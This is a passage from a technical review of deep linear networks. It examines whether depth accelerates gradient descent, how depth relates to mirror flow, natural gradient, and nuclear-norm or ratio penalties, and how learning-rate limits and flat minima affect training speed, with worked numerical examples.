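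When N is 2 or more, no continuous speed factor makes the balanced end-to-end flow on matrices a mirror flow, although one does in the single-output case. On diagonal matrices with positive entries, each entry σ moves on its own, with preconditioner Nσ^{2−2/N}. This is already a mirror flow, and a speed factor that varied with the entries would break the symmetry condition, so the factor must be constant there. On matrices with a single nonzero row, the factor must be proportional to ‖w‖^{(N−1)/N}, by the calculation above. The two families meet at matrices with one nonzero entry, where a continuous factor would have to be both constant and proportional to ‖w‖^{(N−1)/N}, which is impossible.

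The equivalence with mirror flow therefore holds only for models with one output. With several outputs, no single convex function summarises the updates, but the end-to-end rule still reproduces them, and depth still corresponds to an explicit distance, the Riemannian metric that Bah and colleagues derived.

Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, do the reverse. They start from a mirror flow and look for variables u, with w = q(u), on which plain gradient flow gives the same path. This works whenever JJ^T equals the inverse Hessian of the potential, where J is the matrix of derivatives of q. Their main example is the exponentiated gradient method, which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. This method can learn much faster than gradient descent when the inputs are dense and the solution has few nonzero weights. In continuous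 time, it is equivalent to gradient flow on u with w_i = u_i²/4, which is a diagonal network with two tied layers.

The same paper gives a family of potentials, with parameter τ, that interpolates between the two methods. Setting τ = 0 gives gradient descent and τ = 1 gives exponentiated gradient, and τ can also exceed 1. The matching substitution makes w_i proportional to |u_i|^{2/(2−τ)}, so τ = 2 − 2/N corresponds to N tied diagonal layers. More generally, Li and colleagues used Nash's embedding theorem to prove that every mirror flow has a commuting parametrisation that reproduces it.

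These equivalences hold for infinitely small steps. Amid and Warmuth report that the discrete versions stay close to each other in many important cases, where the same worst-case guarantees apply to both, but their paper leaves finding a general condition for this closeness as an open problem.

### Natural gradient descent cancels depth

If depth acts through the choice of distance, then an optimiser whose steps don't depend on how we parameterise the model should cancel the effect of depth. Natural gradient descent is such an optimiser, because it measures a step by how much the model's predictions change, rather than how much its weights change. It treats the loss as the negative log-probability of the labels and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. F is the average of the gradient times its transpose, over the inputs and over labels drawn from the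 model.

The cancellation takes a few lines. Let θ collect the weights of all the layers, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to θ. The gradient for θ is J^T g, and the Fisher matrix for θ is J^T F J. Natural gradient flow on the layers therefore satisfies

J^T F J (dθ/dt) = −J^T g

Since J(dθ/dt) = dw/dt, we can cancel J^T whenever J has full rank, which leaves

F (dw/dt) = −g

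This is natural gradient flow on the plain model, and it does not depend on the number of layers. The argument fails where J loses rank, for instance when every layer is zero. With finite steps, the cancellation is only approximate.

Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021), in *Depth Without the Magic*, tested this on low-rank matrix completion. For the squared error, F is a multiple of the identity, so natural gradient flow at any depth acts like plain gradient flow on the matrix itself. It fits the observed entries and leaves the others unchanged. Gradient descent on two or more layers also changes unobserved entries that share a row or column with an observed one, which lets it fill them in.

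To run the experiment, they worked out the exact natural gradient for products of N matrices. Each layer's update undoes the multiplication by the other layers and contributes one Nth of the plain model's step. On matrices of rank 5, gradient descent on deep products recovered the missing entries from few observations. Natural gradient descent failed at every depth, even after an extensive search over its settings. To check whether the starting point explained the benefit of depth, they also started two- and three-layer models from the products of deeper random networks. This made almost no difference to the results of gradient descent, so the benefit came from how the layers move during training.

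These experiments measured how well the missing entries were recovered, not training speed, but the same algebra applies to the two-example ℓ_4 problem. Its inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Fisher matrix F for an ℓ_4 loss is a constant times the average of xx^T, so F is again a multiple of the identity. Natural gradient descent on the plain model is therefore gradient descent with a rescaled learning rate, and it is just as slow on the small label. Adding layers would not speed it up, because the natural gradient removes the preconditioning that produced the threefold gain.

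Natural gradient descent is therefore no substitute for depth, although the result supports the idea that depth works by changing how distance is measured. Layers change the path only when the optimiser uses ordinary Euclidean distance in θ, as gradient descent does.

### Depth against standard optimisers

Copying the end-to-end rule exactly is useful only if the rule works better than the adaptive optimisers practitioners already have. Arora and colleagues compared depth with such optimisers on the gas-sensor task with the ℓ_4 loss, the setting in which depth had helped most. They trained a three-layer network by gradient descent and a single-layer model by AdaGrad and by AdaDelta, which replaces AdaGrad's growing sum of squared gradients with a decaying average. They chose each method's learning rate by grid search.

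The three-layer network converged faster than both, and AdaGrad was slower even than plain gradient descent. The ℓ_4 loss probably explains AdaGrad's result. In the two-example problem, a weight whose error is 10 has a gradient of 1,000. AdaGrad then divides every later step for that weight by at least 1,000, even after the error and the gradient have both fallen to 1. AdaGrad's steps therefore shrink as the loss flattens and longer steps become safe, whereas the end-to-end rule lengthens its steps.

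Adam, which gradually forgets old gradients, was considerably faster on the single-layer model than gradient descent was on the deeper network. So even on a loss where depth helps, a standard optimiser did better without extra layers, using a different preconditioner from the one depth produces. The abstract's statement that depth can help more than "some common acceleration schemes" applies to AdaGrad and AdaDelta, but not to Adam.

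Arora and colleagues then trained networks of depth 2 and 3 with Adam itself, and both converged faster than the single-layer model under Adam. They suggest that the acceleration from depth may be "somewhat orthogonal" to what explicit methods provide. This evidence is weaker than the previous comparison, because all three models used Adam's default learning rate in the TensorFlow library. Adam moves each weight by an amount that depends little on the size of its gradient, so if the scalar layers grow above 1, each step in the first layer changes w more. Depth may have raised an effective learning rate that was too low for the plain model. The end-to-end rule can't be used to test this explanation, because its derivation assumes gradient descent.

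Defenders of depth can reply that it adds almost no overhead when there is a single output. The three-layer network for the gas-sensor task has 130 weights instead of the linear model's 128, while Adam would add two running averages for each of those 128 weights, or 256 numbers. The extra layers also need no new optimiser code, since ordinary training software computes their gradients automatically.

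This advantage over the hand-written rule is small, because the rule stores nothing extra, but the advantage grows with the number of outputs. For a model with 128 inputs and 10 outputs, a second layer that preserves every possible linear map can be a 10×10 matrix. This adds 100 weights to the original 1,280 and avoids a matrix decomposition at every step.

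## Can a penalty on norm or rank stand in for depth?

A model with a single output has only one singular value, the length of w, but a model with several outputs has several. Depth makes the large ones grow first, which pulls the end-to-end matrix towards low rank. Penalties on a matrix's norm or rank also favour low rank, so they are the obvious candidates to replace the extra layers.

### How depth separates the singular values

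In 2019, Arora, Cohen and colleagues worked out how each singular value moves, in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. Write W as a sum of terms σ_r u_r v_r^T. As W changes, its singular vectors can turn, but a unit vector can only turn at right angles to itself, so the turning adds nothing to u_r^T (dW/dt) v_r. That quantity is therefore the rate of change of σ_r. The end-to-end update rule multiplies the part of the gradient along u_r v_r^T by the preconditioner's eigenvalue, N σ_r^{2−2/N}, so

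dσ_r/dt = −N σ_r^{2−2/N} (u_r^T G v_r)

The bracket is the slope of the plain loss with respect to σ_r. In the plain model, where N = 1, the factor N σ_r^{2−2/N} is 1. This equation holds for any smooth loss if the layers are balanced, and the single-mode equation of Saxe and colleagues is a special case of it.

To see what the factor does, suppose the data consist of one measurement, which fixes a weighted sum of the entries of W. Once the singular vectors stop changing, the slopes of the loss with respect to any two singular values keep a constant ratio, so we can write one value as a function of the other. Let the slope for the first value be twice the slope for the second, and start both values at 0.01.

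| Depth | Second value when the first reaches 1 | Second value when the first reaches 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N = 1 | 0.51 | 50 |
| N = 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| N = 3 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| N = 4 | 0.033 | 0.039 |

With two layers, the second value grows as the square root of the first. With three or more, it has a ceiling, which is 0.08 for three layers and 0.04 for four. Smaller starting values widen the gap. If both values in the two-layer network start at 0.001, the second is 0.03 when the first reaches 1.

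Doubling the learning rate makes both values change twice as fast, so the table stays the same. The table shows which matrices the network passes through, but not how quickly.

Cohen and Razin describe the result as greedy learning. The singular values start near zero and stay there for a while, then rise one after another until the matrix fits the data and training stops. If a matrix with a few large singular values fits the data, the others stay near zero.

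### What weight decay on the layers adds

Weight decay on every layer of a linear network amounts to a penalty on the end-to-end matrix. The smallest total that any set of N layers with product W can have is

min Σ_j ‖W_j‖² = N Σ_r σ_r^{2/N}

where ‖W_j‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Balanced layers reach this minimum, since each of them has singular values σ_r^{1/N}. Unbalanced layers cost more. The scalar layers 10 and 0.1 have a total of 100.01, while the layers 1 and 1 have the same product and a total of 2.

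For N = 2, the right-hand side is twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) derives this from the fact that the nuclear norm of a product is at most the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms. As N grows, σ^{2/N} approaches 1 for every positive σ, so the sum Σσ^{2/N} approaches the rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 and one with singular values 4 and 3 both have a sum of 25 for N = 1. Their sums are 5 and 7 for N = 2, 2.9 and 4.6 for N = 3, and approach 1 and 2 as N grows. According to *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025), the penalty matches rank more closely when N exceeds 2 but is no longer convex.

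In *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) study approximating a target matrix under squared error. They show that minimising the error plus (λ/N) Σ_j ‖W_j‖² over the layers gives the same end-to-end matrices as minimising the error plus λ Σ_r σ_r^{2/N} over W directly. The minimiser has the same singular vectors as the target, so each of its singular values can be found separately, and it is zero if the target's corresponding singular value is below a threshold.

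Weight decay on a deep linear network removes weak directions and barely changes strong ones. For example, suppose the target has singular values 10 and 0.4, and λ = 1. Weight decay shrinks these to 5 and 0.2 in the plain model, to 9.5 and 0 with two layers, and to about 9.85 and 0 with three. With three layers, the minimiser is zero for target singular values below 0.88 and jumps to half the target value at that threshold.

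Without decay, a deep linear model reaches 10 and 0.4 for any N, if training starts from small weights with some component along each mode. The extra layers delay learning of the weak direction, but the model still learns it because the loss has its only minimum at the target. So when the data determine the answer, depth and the penalty have different effects.

The paths also differ, because layer-wise decay of this strength shrinks each singular value σ of W at the rate 2λσ, while the equivalent penalty on the plain model shrinks it at the rate (2λ/N) σ^{2/N−1}. When N is 3 or more, the second rate grows without limit as σ approaches zero. At σ = 0.001, with N = 3 and λ = 0.1, the two rates are 0.0002 and 0.67. The first rate is the second multiplied by N σ^{2−2/N}, the factor from the singular-value equation. Gradient descent on the decayed network therefore applies the end-to-end preconditioner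 to the gradient of the penalised loss, which the plain model lacks even with the equivalent penalty.

### Depth against the nuclear norm

The effect of depth without weight decay is clearest when many matrices fit the data, as in matrix completion. A standard method picks the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a two-layer network does the same if it takes small steps and starts close to zero. By analogy with weight decay, one might guess that deeper networks minimise Σσ^{2/N}.

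Arora and colleagues showed that a network with N layers does not always find the fit that minimises Σσ^{2/N}, where the σ are the singular values. They took symmetric measurement matrices that commute with one another, and started every layer at a tiny multiple of the identity. If gradient flow reaches a fit in the limit of ever smaller starts, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm among the positive semidefinite fits, whether N is 2 or 50. In one case they constructed, the network reaches the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, ..., 0. Adding ε to the two off-diagonal entries that link the first two rows gives another fit, with nonzero singular values 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The nuclear norm stays at 2, but Σσ^{2/3}, the penalty for three layers, falls from 2 to 1.94 at ε = 0.5, so the three-layer network does not minimise it. At ε = 1 the matrix still fits and has rank 1, so the network does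 not find the lowest rank here.

Their experiments are evidence against the nuclear-norm conjecture. They drew random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed some of the entries, and trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 with hidden layers of width 100, so the architecture did not limit the rank. The learning rate and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 0.001. When many entries were revealed, all the networks and the minimum-nuclear-norm method recovered the true matrix. With fewer entries, the networks had lower errors than the nuclear-norm solution, and depths 3 and 4 did much better than depth 2. The networks' solutions had a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, which is a smooth count of the significant singular values.

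Some of the deeper networks' advantage depends on the scale of the initial weights. Halving and quartering these weights improved the two-layer results and left depths 3 and 4 unchanged. Arora and colleagues think two layers might eventually catch up, but only with initial weights much smaller than practitioners normally use. This fits the singular-value equation, in which smaller initial weights also widen the gaps for N = 2.

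### A case where every norm grows

Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen went further in 2020 and constructed a problem on which a linear network of depth 2 or more drives every norm to infinity. The task is to fill in the missing top-left entry x of a 2×2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both 1 and whose bottom-right entry is 0. Razin and Cohen give a short proof in their lecture notes.

Every completion has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. But in a balanced network under gradient flow, the determinant of W never changes sign. By the singular-value equation, when N ≥ 2, a singular value slows at least in proportion to its size as it nears zero. It therefore cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant cannot pass through zero.

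Suppose the determinant starts positive, as it does for half of all random starts. The product of the diagonal entries must then stay larger than the product of the off-diagonal ones. If the three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, x has to exceed 0.99²/0.01, or about 98, and if they are within 0.001, it has to exceed 998. So x goes to infinity as the loss approaches zero, and so does every norm of W. A minimum-norm method would keep x finite. For example, the nuclear norm of the completed matrix is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0.

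At x = 0, both singular values are 1. As x grows, the larger one grows and the smaller one shrinks towards zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1, though its exact rank stays at 2. Rank, unlike the norms, describes the network's tendency in this problem, but the earlier diagonal example shows that networks do not always minimise rank.

The argument assumes exact balance, but Cohen and Razin note that such results extend to small imbalances. The argument rules out norm minimisation as a general description of the solutions that deep models reach, but leaves open whether some other penalty leads to equally good solutions on ordinary completion problems.

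### A ratio penalty on the plain model

Zhao tested this directly with the penalty

R(W) = ‖W‖_* / ‖W‖

the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm. A matrix of rank 1 has a ratio of 1, and a matrix with r equal singular values has a ratio of √r. The ratio does not change when W is multiplied by a constant, so unlike the nuclear norm it does not shrink the whole matrix. Its derivative with respect to σ_r is

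(1/‖W‖) (1 − σ_r ‖W‖_* / ‖W‖²)

Gradient descent on the penalty therefore increases singular values above ‖W‖²/‖W‖_* and decreases those below it. For singular values 3 and 1, the dividing line is 10/4 = 2.5, so the 3 grows and the 1 shrinks. This resembles the effect of depth, where large values outrun small ones. (Zhao's printed gradient omits a factor of ‖W‖ in the first term, a slip that probably affects only the theoretical analysis.)

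The main experiments used random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 with 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the learning rate was 0.001 for every optimiser, and training ran for up to 500,000 iterations. The table gives the test error, with the effective rank in brackets, for a penalty strength of λ = 0.05.

| Optimiser and depth | No penalty | Nuclear norm | Ratio |
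| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, N = 1 | 1.00 (79) | 0.36 (6) | 0.0000004 (5) |
| Adam, N = 3 | 0.04 (6) | 0.30 (5) | 0.0000004 (5) |
| Gradient descent, N = 1 | 0.83 (72) | 0.82 (59) | 0.81 (67) |
| Gradient descent, N = 3 | 0.00001 (5) | 0.24 (4) | 0.51 (3) |

Under Adam, the plain model with the ratio penalty recovered the matrix as well as any deep network. It also beat the minimum-nuclear-norm method and two other completion algorithms by at least a factor of ten, even with few visible entries. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty was almost useless at depth 1. At depth 3 it was harmful at this strength, but at λ = 0.0001 it made the rank fall earlier.

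The result partly held on MovieLens100K, a set of film ratings from 944 users. With 90% of the ratings used for training, the plain model under Adam had a root-mean-square error of 1.844 without the penalty and 0.915 with it. Specialised recommendation models had errors between 0.883 and 0.958. Under gradient descent, the error stayed at 2.8 with or without the penalty.

The size of the steps probably explains much of the gap between the two optimisers. In the plain model, the loss has zero gradient on every hidden entry, so only the penalty can move them. Once the model fits the visible entries, its Frobenius norm is about 100, and the penalty's gradient on a typical hidden entry is at most about 0.001. Gradient descent multiplies this by λ and the learning rate, which gives a step of at most about 0.00000005. Half a million steps then move the entry by at most about 0.025, while the true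 entries are typically about 2 in size. Adam divides each entry's gradient by its recent size, so it can move the same entry by about 0.001 per step, however small λ is.

Zhao's other results fit this explanation. Changing λ between 0.000001 and 0.1 hardly affected the plain model's success under Adam. AdaGrad and AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, have divisors that never shrink, and both failed at depth 1, with errors of 0.58 and 0.83. The penalty's gradient is largest at the start, when W is near zero, so those methods keep taking tiny steps. If step size is the cause, plain gradient descent might also work with a much larger learning rate. The plain loss in these experiments allows any rate below 1, but Zhao reports only rates of 0.001 and less.

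These results are consistent with the theorem that no added penalty gives the same updates as three or more layers. The theorem doesn't cover Adam, and Zhao matched only the final matrix, not the steps that led to it. The theorem also doesn't predict the failure under gradient descent, because it concerns the updates, not the matrix they lead to. Zhao asks whether Adam and the penalty together reproduce the effect of depth, and answers, "We suspect not."

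Recent papers have continued to develop explicit penalties that don't use layers. *Quaternion Nuclear Norms Over Frobenius Norms Minimization for Robust Matrix Completion* (2025) applies the same ratio to matrices of quaternions, four-part numbers that can encode colour. *Low-Rank Tensor Completion Based on Fractional Regularization with Ky Fan p-k Norm* (2026) changes the denominator so that the ratio is smallest exactly on matrices of rank at most k, where the user chooses k. Zhao's ratio is smallest at rank 1. *Noisy Low-Rank Matrix Completion via Transformed L_1 Regularization and its Theoretical Properties* (2025) uses a different non-convex penalty and proves that, if the true rank is bounded, the error falls at the rate √(d log d / n) for a matrix of size d with n observations. The estimate's rank then also stays bounded as the matrix grows, though it need not equal the true rank.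 Such guarantees make explicit penalties a serious alternative to depth for recovering a matrix, but they don't cover the speed of gradient descent.

### Which solution, and how fast

Zhao claims in the abstract that the penalty makes depth "no longer necessary for learning", and also reports faster convergence. The penalised plain model settled in about 10,000 iterations, against about 100,000 for deep networks under gradient descent. But deep networks under Adam without any penalty were also about ten times as fast as under gradient descent, so the gain in speed came mainly from Adam, while the penalty determined the solution. Because every optimiser used the same learning rate, even the tenfold difference is weak evidence of how fast each could go.

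Matrix completion is a poor test of acceleration. The loss in Zhao's experiments is the sum of squared errors on the visible entries, so gradient descent on the plain model with η = 0.5 fits them all in one step. No deep network can train faster than that, but the step leaves the hidden entries unchanged. In the runs without a penalty, deeper networks under gradient descent recovered the matrix better but took longer to settle.

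Weight decay acts slowly when the penalty is weak. At the decay rate given above, a singular value that the loss gradient no longer acts on shrinks by a factor of e in time 1/(2λ). *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) attributes a slow time scale in grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, to the penalty from layer-wise decay.

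Weight decay also barely increases the largest stable step. Kamber and Parhi give the curvatures at the minimum for a single target value. For N = 3, a target of 1 and λ = 0.1, decay lowers the largest curvature from 6 to about 5.7, so the stable step grows by about 6%, and the product ends 3% short of its target. The plain model has a curvature of 2 on the same loss, so its largest stable step is three times that of the three-layer model without decay.

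The 2018 claim of acceleration was about regression with a single output and an ℓ_p loss, where these penalties can't replace depth. With one output, the weights form a row vector w, which has only one singular value, so its nuclear and Frobenius norms are equal. For every nonzero w, Zhao's ratio is therefore 1 and its gradient is zero, and the rank is 1.

A penalty on the length of w does have a gradient, but it pushes w in the wrong direction. In the two-example ℓ_4 problem, the plain model is slow because the second weight climbs from 0 towards 1 in ever smaller steps. Adding (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss pulls that weight back towards zero at every step. If μ is above about 0.0011, the weight never comes within 0.1 of its target, whereas the two-layer rule gets it that close in about 1,700 steps.

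## Does the speed-up survive when each model gets its best learning rate?

Arora and colleagues repeated the gas-sensor runs, in which deeper networks had converged faster at a shared learning rate, but tried several learning rates for each model and kept the fastest. Under the ℓ_4 loss, networks of depth 2 and 3 were still much faster than the single-layer model. Under the square loss they were slightly slower, so their earlier speed-up with that loss had come from the shared learning rate.

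The test was still coarse, because the search covered ten learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5, rising by factors of 5 and 2 in turn (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5). A model that diverges above 0.049 has to train at 0.01, about a fifth of the rate it could use, while a model with a limit of 0.051 can train at 0.05. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps when progress is slow, so the grid alone can make one model look up to five times as fast as another. That is easily enough to account for the slight disadvantage under the square loss. Arora and colleagues plot the ℓ_4 advantage but don't state its size or the winning learning rates, so it is hard to tell how much of it the grid could explain.

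A small replication gave mixed results. In a course project with Guillaume Levy, described in *Implicit Acceleration by Overparameterization*, Wang (2024) trained models with one, two and three linear layers on the gas-sensor data and a dataset of abalone measurements, again with a grid search over learning rates. Deeper models sometimes did better and sometimes worse than the single-layer model or Adam, depending on the dataset and the initial weights, and the loss occasionally jumped in bursts. A student project can't overturn the 2018 result, but it suggests the result is sensitive to the setup.

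### A bound for the rule, not for the layers

Arora and colleagues also derive the size of the speed-up on the two-example ℓ_4 problem, where the weight a has a large label y_1 and the weight b has a small label y_2. The plain model can't use a learning rate above 2/y_1². Let ε_1 and ε_2 be the starting sizes of a and b. The derivation assumes that the network is balanced and has depth 2, that ε_1/ε_2 is about y_1/y_2, that y_2 is about 1, and that ε_1 is much smaller than 1 but ε_1 y_1 is much larger than 1.

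They set η = 1/(2ε_1 y_1²). At the start w points almost entirely along a, so the first step of the end-to-end rule adds about 2ηε_1 y_1³ = y_1 to a. This step brings a, the large weight, to its target and raises ‖w‖ to about y_1. From then on, b moves as it would under plain gradient descent with an effective learning rate of ηy_1 = 1/(2ε_1 y_1). Dividing this rate by the plain model's learning-rate limit gives a speed-up of at least y_1/(4ε_1).

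Let y_1 = 1,000, y_2 = 1, ε_1 = 0.1 and ε_2 = 0.0001. The bound gives a speed-up factor of 2,500, with η = 5×10⁻⁶. The rule's first step matches the derivation, taking a from 0.1 to 999.8 and b to about 0.5.

Gradient descent on the two layers, by contrast, updates two numbers whose product is a, the scalar layer and the first entry of the vector layer. Because the layers are balanced, both numbers equal √0.1, or about 0.316. The gradient of the plain loss with respect to a is about −10⁹, so the step multiplies each number by about 5,000 and takes both to 1,581. Their product is then 2.5 million, while the target is 1,000. The next gradient scales with the cube of that error, and training diverges.

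The rule does not capture this because its derivation drops the term in η². Let x = ηy_1³. One step multiplies a by (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x², but the rule keeps only 1 + 2x. The omitted x² is x/2 times the 2x term. At the chosen learning rate, x/2 equals y_1/(4ε_1), which is the speed-up the bound predicts, so the rule describes the network less accurately as the predicted speed-up grows.

Cohen and Razin's 2024 claim of arbitrarily large speed-ups also concerns the rule rather than the layers. Even for the rule, the step size in the 2018 bound must be set precisely. In the example, the rule diverges within a few steps if the learning rate is 2% higher or lower.

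### The largest safe step for two layers

What can the actual layers do on this problem? The answer takes a short calculation, which is not in the 2018 paper. While a dominates, both numbers that make up a have the same value s, so a = s², and one step gives

s ← s (1 + η(y_1 − s²)³)

Let u = s²/y_1 be the fraction of the target reached so far, and let κ = ηy_1³. Then

u ← u (1 + κ(1 − u)³)²

A step that overshoots to some u above 1 need not be fatal. The next step multiplies s by 1 − κ(u − 1)³, and s grows in size only if this factor is below −1. Training therefore diverges once u exceeds 1 + (2/κ)^{1/3}, and otherwise the overshoot shrinks. The largest safe κ is the one at which the worst overshoot from anywhere below the target lands exactly on this boundary. That happens at κ = 125/32, where u = 1/5 jumps to u = 9/5. Gradient descent on the layers is thus safe from every start below the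 target if

η ≤ 125/(32 y_1³) ≈ 3.9/y_1³

Once a has settled near y_1, the effective rate for b is ηy_1, or about 3.9/y_1². The plain model's largest stable rate is 2/y_1², so the gain is just under twofold whatever the size of the labels. A third layer doesn't raise the gain, since the same calculation gives an effective rate of about 3.3/y_1² if no layer may cross zero. The earlier example with y_1 = 10 showed a threefold gain because the plain model was run at half its largest stable step.

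A larger step can work if it happens to suit the starting point. From ε_1 = 0.1, a learning rate of 9.9×10⁻⁸ multiplies each of the two numbers by 100, so a reaches its target in one step. The gain is about ½√(y_1/ε_1), or 50 here. But a learning rate 7% higher or lower makes the layers diverge. The table compares the options for y_1 = 1,000.

| Update | Learning rate | Effective rate for b | Steps until b is within 0.1 of its target |
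| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model, just below its limit | 2×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 25 million |
| Two layers, safe from any start | 3.9×10⁻⁹ | 3.9×10⁻⁶ | 13 million |
| Two layers, step fitted to the start | 9.9×10⁻⁸ | 9.9×10⁻⁵ | 500,000 |
| End-to-end rule, step fitted to the start | 5×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻³ | 10,000 |

This makes a grid search harder to interpret. With y_1 = 10, the plain model's learning-rate limit is 0.02, and the 2018 grid would give it 0.01. Only 0.001 is safe for the two-layer network from every start, and it gives b an effective rate of 0.01 as well, so the two models tie. If a starts at 0.01, the network also converges at 0.005, and b then moves five times as fast as in the plain model, but if a starts at 0.02, the network diverges at 0.005. So a small difference in the initial weights determines whether the grid search measures a fivefold speed-up or none.

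### When the weights keep growing

A twofold speed-up seems too small to explain the gap that Arora and colleagues call significant. The two-example problem may understate how much depth can help, because w stops growing as soon as the large label is fitted. Cohen and Razin's proof sketch relies on w continuing to grow along the flat valley.

It is easy to build a case where real layers gain in this way. Let both labels be 1 and let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The loss is

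L(a, b) = ¼(a − 1)⁴ + ¼(0.01b − 1)⁴

and its minimum is at a = 1, b = 100. The error in a limits the plain model to learning rates below 2. At that limit the second prediction's error shrinks by only 0.02% in the first step, and the plain model needs about 250,000 steps to bring it down to 0.1.

A balanced two-layer network can safely use η = 3. It fits a within a few steps, after which ‖w‖ is about 1 and b starts to climb slowly. As b grows, it lengthens w, which makes the next steps larger. Most of the gradient also now lies along w, where depth doubles the step. Integrating the end-to-end rule, which is accurate here because each step changes the weights only slightly, gives about 1,100 steps, a speed-up of more than 200-fold. The speed-up is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the second input. So it can survive when each model gets its best fixed learning rate.

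This particular problem is easy to fix, though. Multiplying the second input by 100 makes the two coordinates identical, and the plain model then reaches the minimum in one step with η = 1. It is unclear whether the gas-sensor result has the same cause. That explanation would require the weights to keep growing after the largest errors have gone, and Arora and colleagues don't report how the weights grew.

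### Curvature at the minimum

With the square loss, the curvature at the minimum is nonzero and limits the learning rate. For a single mode with equal layers, this curvature is N s^{2−2/N}. A network could conceivably avoid this limit by converging to a different minimum, since many sets of layers have the same product.

It can't, as Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, proved for whitened inputs. For the average squared error, without a factor of ½, they show that the flattest of all the minima has a largest curvature of

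2N σ^{2−2/N}

where σ is the largest singular value of the best linear map. Gradient descent can't settle at any minimum unless η is at most 1/(Nσ^{2−2/N}). For scalar layers w_1, ..., w_N with product τ and inputs of unit size, the curvature at a minimum is 2τ² times the sum of the 1/w_j². Two layers equal to 1 give a curvature of 4, while layers of 10 and 0.1 give about 200. Equal layers are the flattest choice. If training starts beside a sharp minimum, gradient descent with a larger step slides along the valley of minima until it reaches a flatter part.

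Real inputs aren't white, and Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, drop that assumption for models with one output. Let w* be the best weight vector and q the average squared size of the inputs along the direction of w*. Every minimum then has a largest curvature of at least

2N q ‖w*‖^{2−2/N}

so the learning rate has to stay below about 1/(Nq‖w*‖^{2−2/N}). They trained networks of different depths over a range of learning rates, and at each depth training succeeded up to a threshold that matched this formula. The threshold didn't depend on the scale of the initial weights. Training could even succeed when the curvature at the start was well above 2/η, because the network moved to a flatter region.

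The factor ‖w*‖^{2−2/N} in this limit does not itself slow the deep network, because the preconditioner multiplies every step by the same factor at the minimum. The factor N does slow it, because at the largest learning rate the network moves w at a rate of 1/q along w* but only 1/(Nq) at right angles to it. With white inputs, the plain model's limit is 1/q in every direction, so near the minimum the deep network is N times slower at right angles to w* and no faster along it. This is consistent with the small loss of speed in the tuned square-loss runs, though on real data the comparison also depends on how w* lies relative to the main directions of the inputs.

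Small initial weights put deeper models at a further disadvantage. The curvature is close to zero when the weights are near zero, and Marion and Chizat show that it is proportional to the depth by the end of training. A fixed learning rate must be small enough for the end of training, where the curvature is highest, so it is smaller than necessary during the slow escape from the origin. An ℓ_4 loss reverses this order. If some w fits every example exactly, the curvature there is zero at every depth, so none of the limits above apply.

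The gas-sensor data lie between these cases. Arora and colleagues computed the lowest possible ℓ_4 loss with a separate numerical optimiser and subtracted it from their curves, so the best linear model presumably leaves some error. Near such a minimum, the ℓ_4 loss behaves like a square loss that weights each example by its squared error, and the curvature is no longer zero. Depth is then limited there in the same way as under the square loss, so its advantage on this dataset probably arose earlier in training.

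### Steps beyond the stable limit

The learning rate limit of 2 divided by the curvature applies close to a minimum, and gradient descent on nonlinear networks often makes progress above it. Recent work on the square loss finds that deep linear networks can also exceed the limit without diverging, but they don't converge, which suggests that larger steps wouldn't make them train faster.

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, trained a three-layer network to match a 50×50 matrix with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. By their formula, these modes become unstable at learning rates of about 0.031, 0.033 and 0.036. Above each threshold, the corresponding singular value of the end-to-end matrix alternates between a value below its target and one above it. As the learning rate rises further, the period of the oscillation doubles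 repeatedly until the oscillation becomes chaotic. The oscillation gradually balances the layers, which takes the network to its flattest minimum. If the learning rate is too high even for that minimum, the oscillation continues. Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with nonlinear networks, where directions of negative curvature often allow an escape.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study how far the learning rate can exceed the convergence limit in a chain of N equal scalar layers. They find the largest learning rate at which every overshoot returns below the target without any layer crossing zero, a worst-case test much like the one behind 3.9/y_1³. Convergence requires a learning rate below 2 divided by the curvature at the minimum. The largest learning rate that passes their test is above this limit at every depth.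 For two layers it is 3√3 − 2, or about 3.2, divided by the curvature, and this multiple grows like the logarithm of N. However, when the target is 1, the curvature itself grows in proportion to N, so the largest learning rate that passes still shrinks, roughly as (log N)/N.

Parallel chains allow somewhat larger steps. Kim and Lee show that if H chains of depth N add their outputs and share the target equally, the curvature falls by a factor of H^{1−2/N}. With two chains of 20 layers, the curvature is about 1.9 times lower than with one, so the largest stable step is about 1.9 times larger. Gradient flow concentrates the target in one chain, but large steps make that arrangement unstable, and the resulting oscillations spread the target between the chains.

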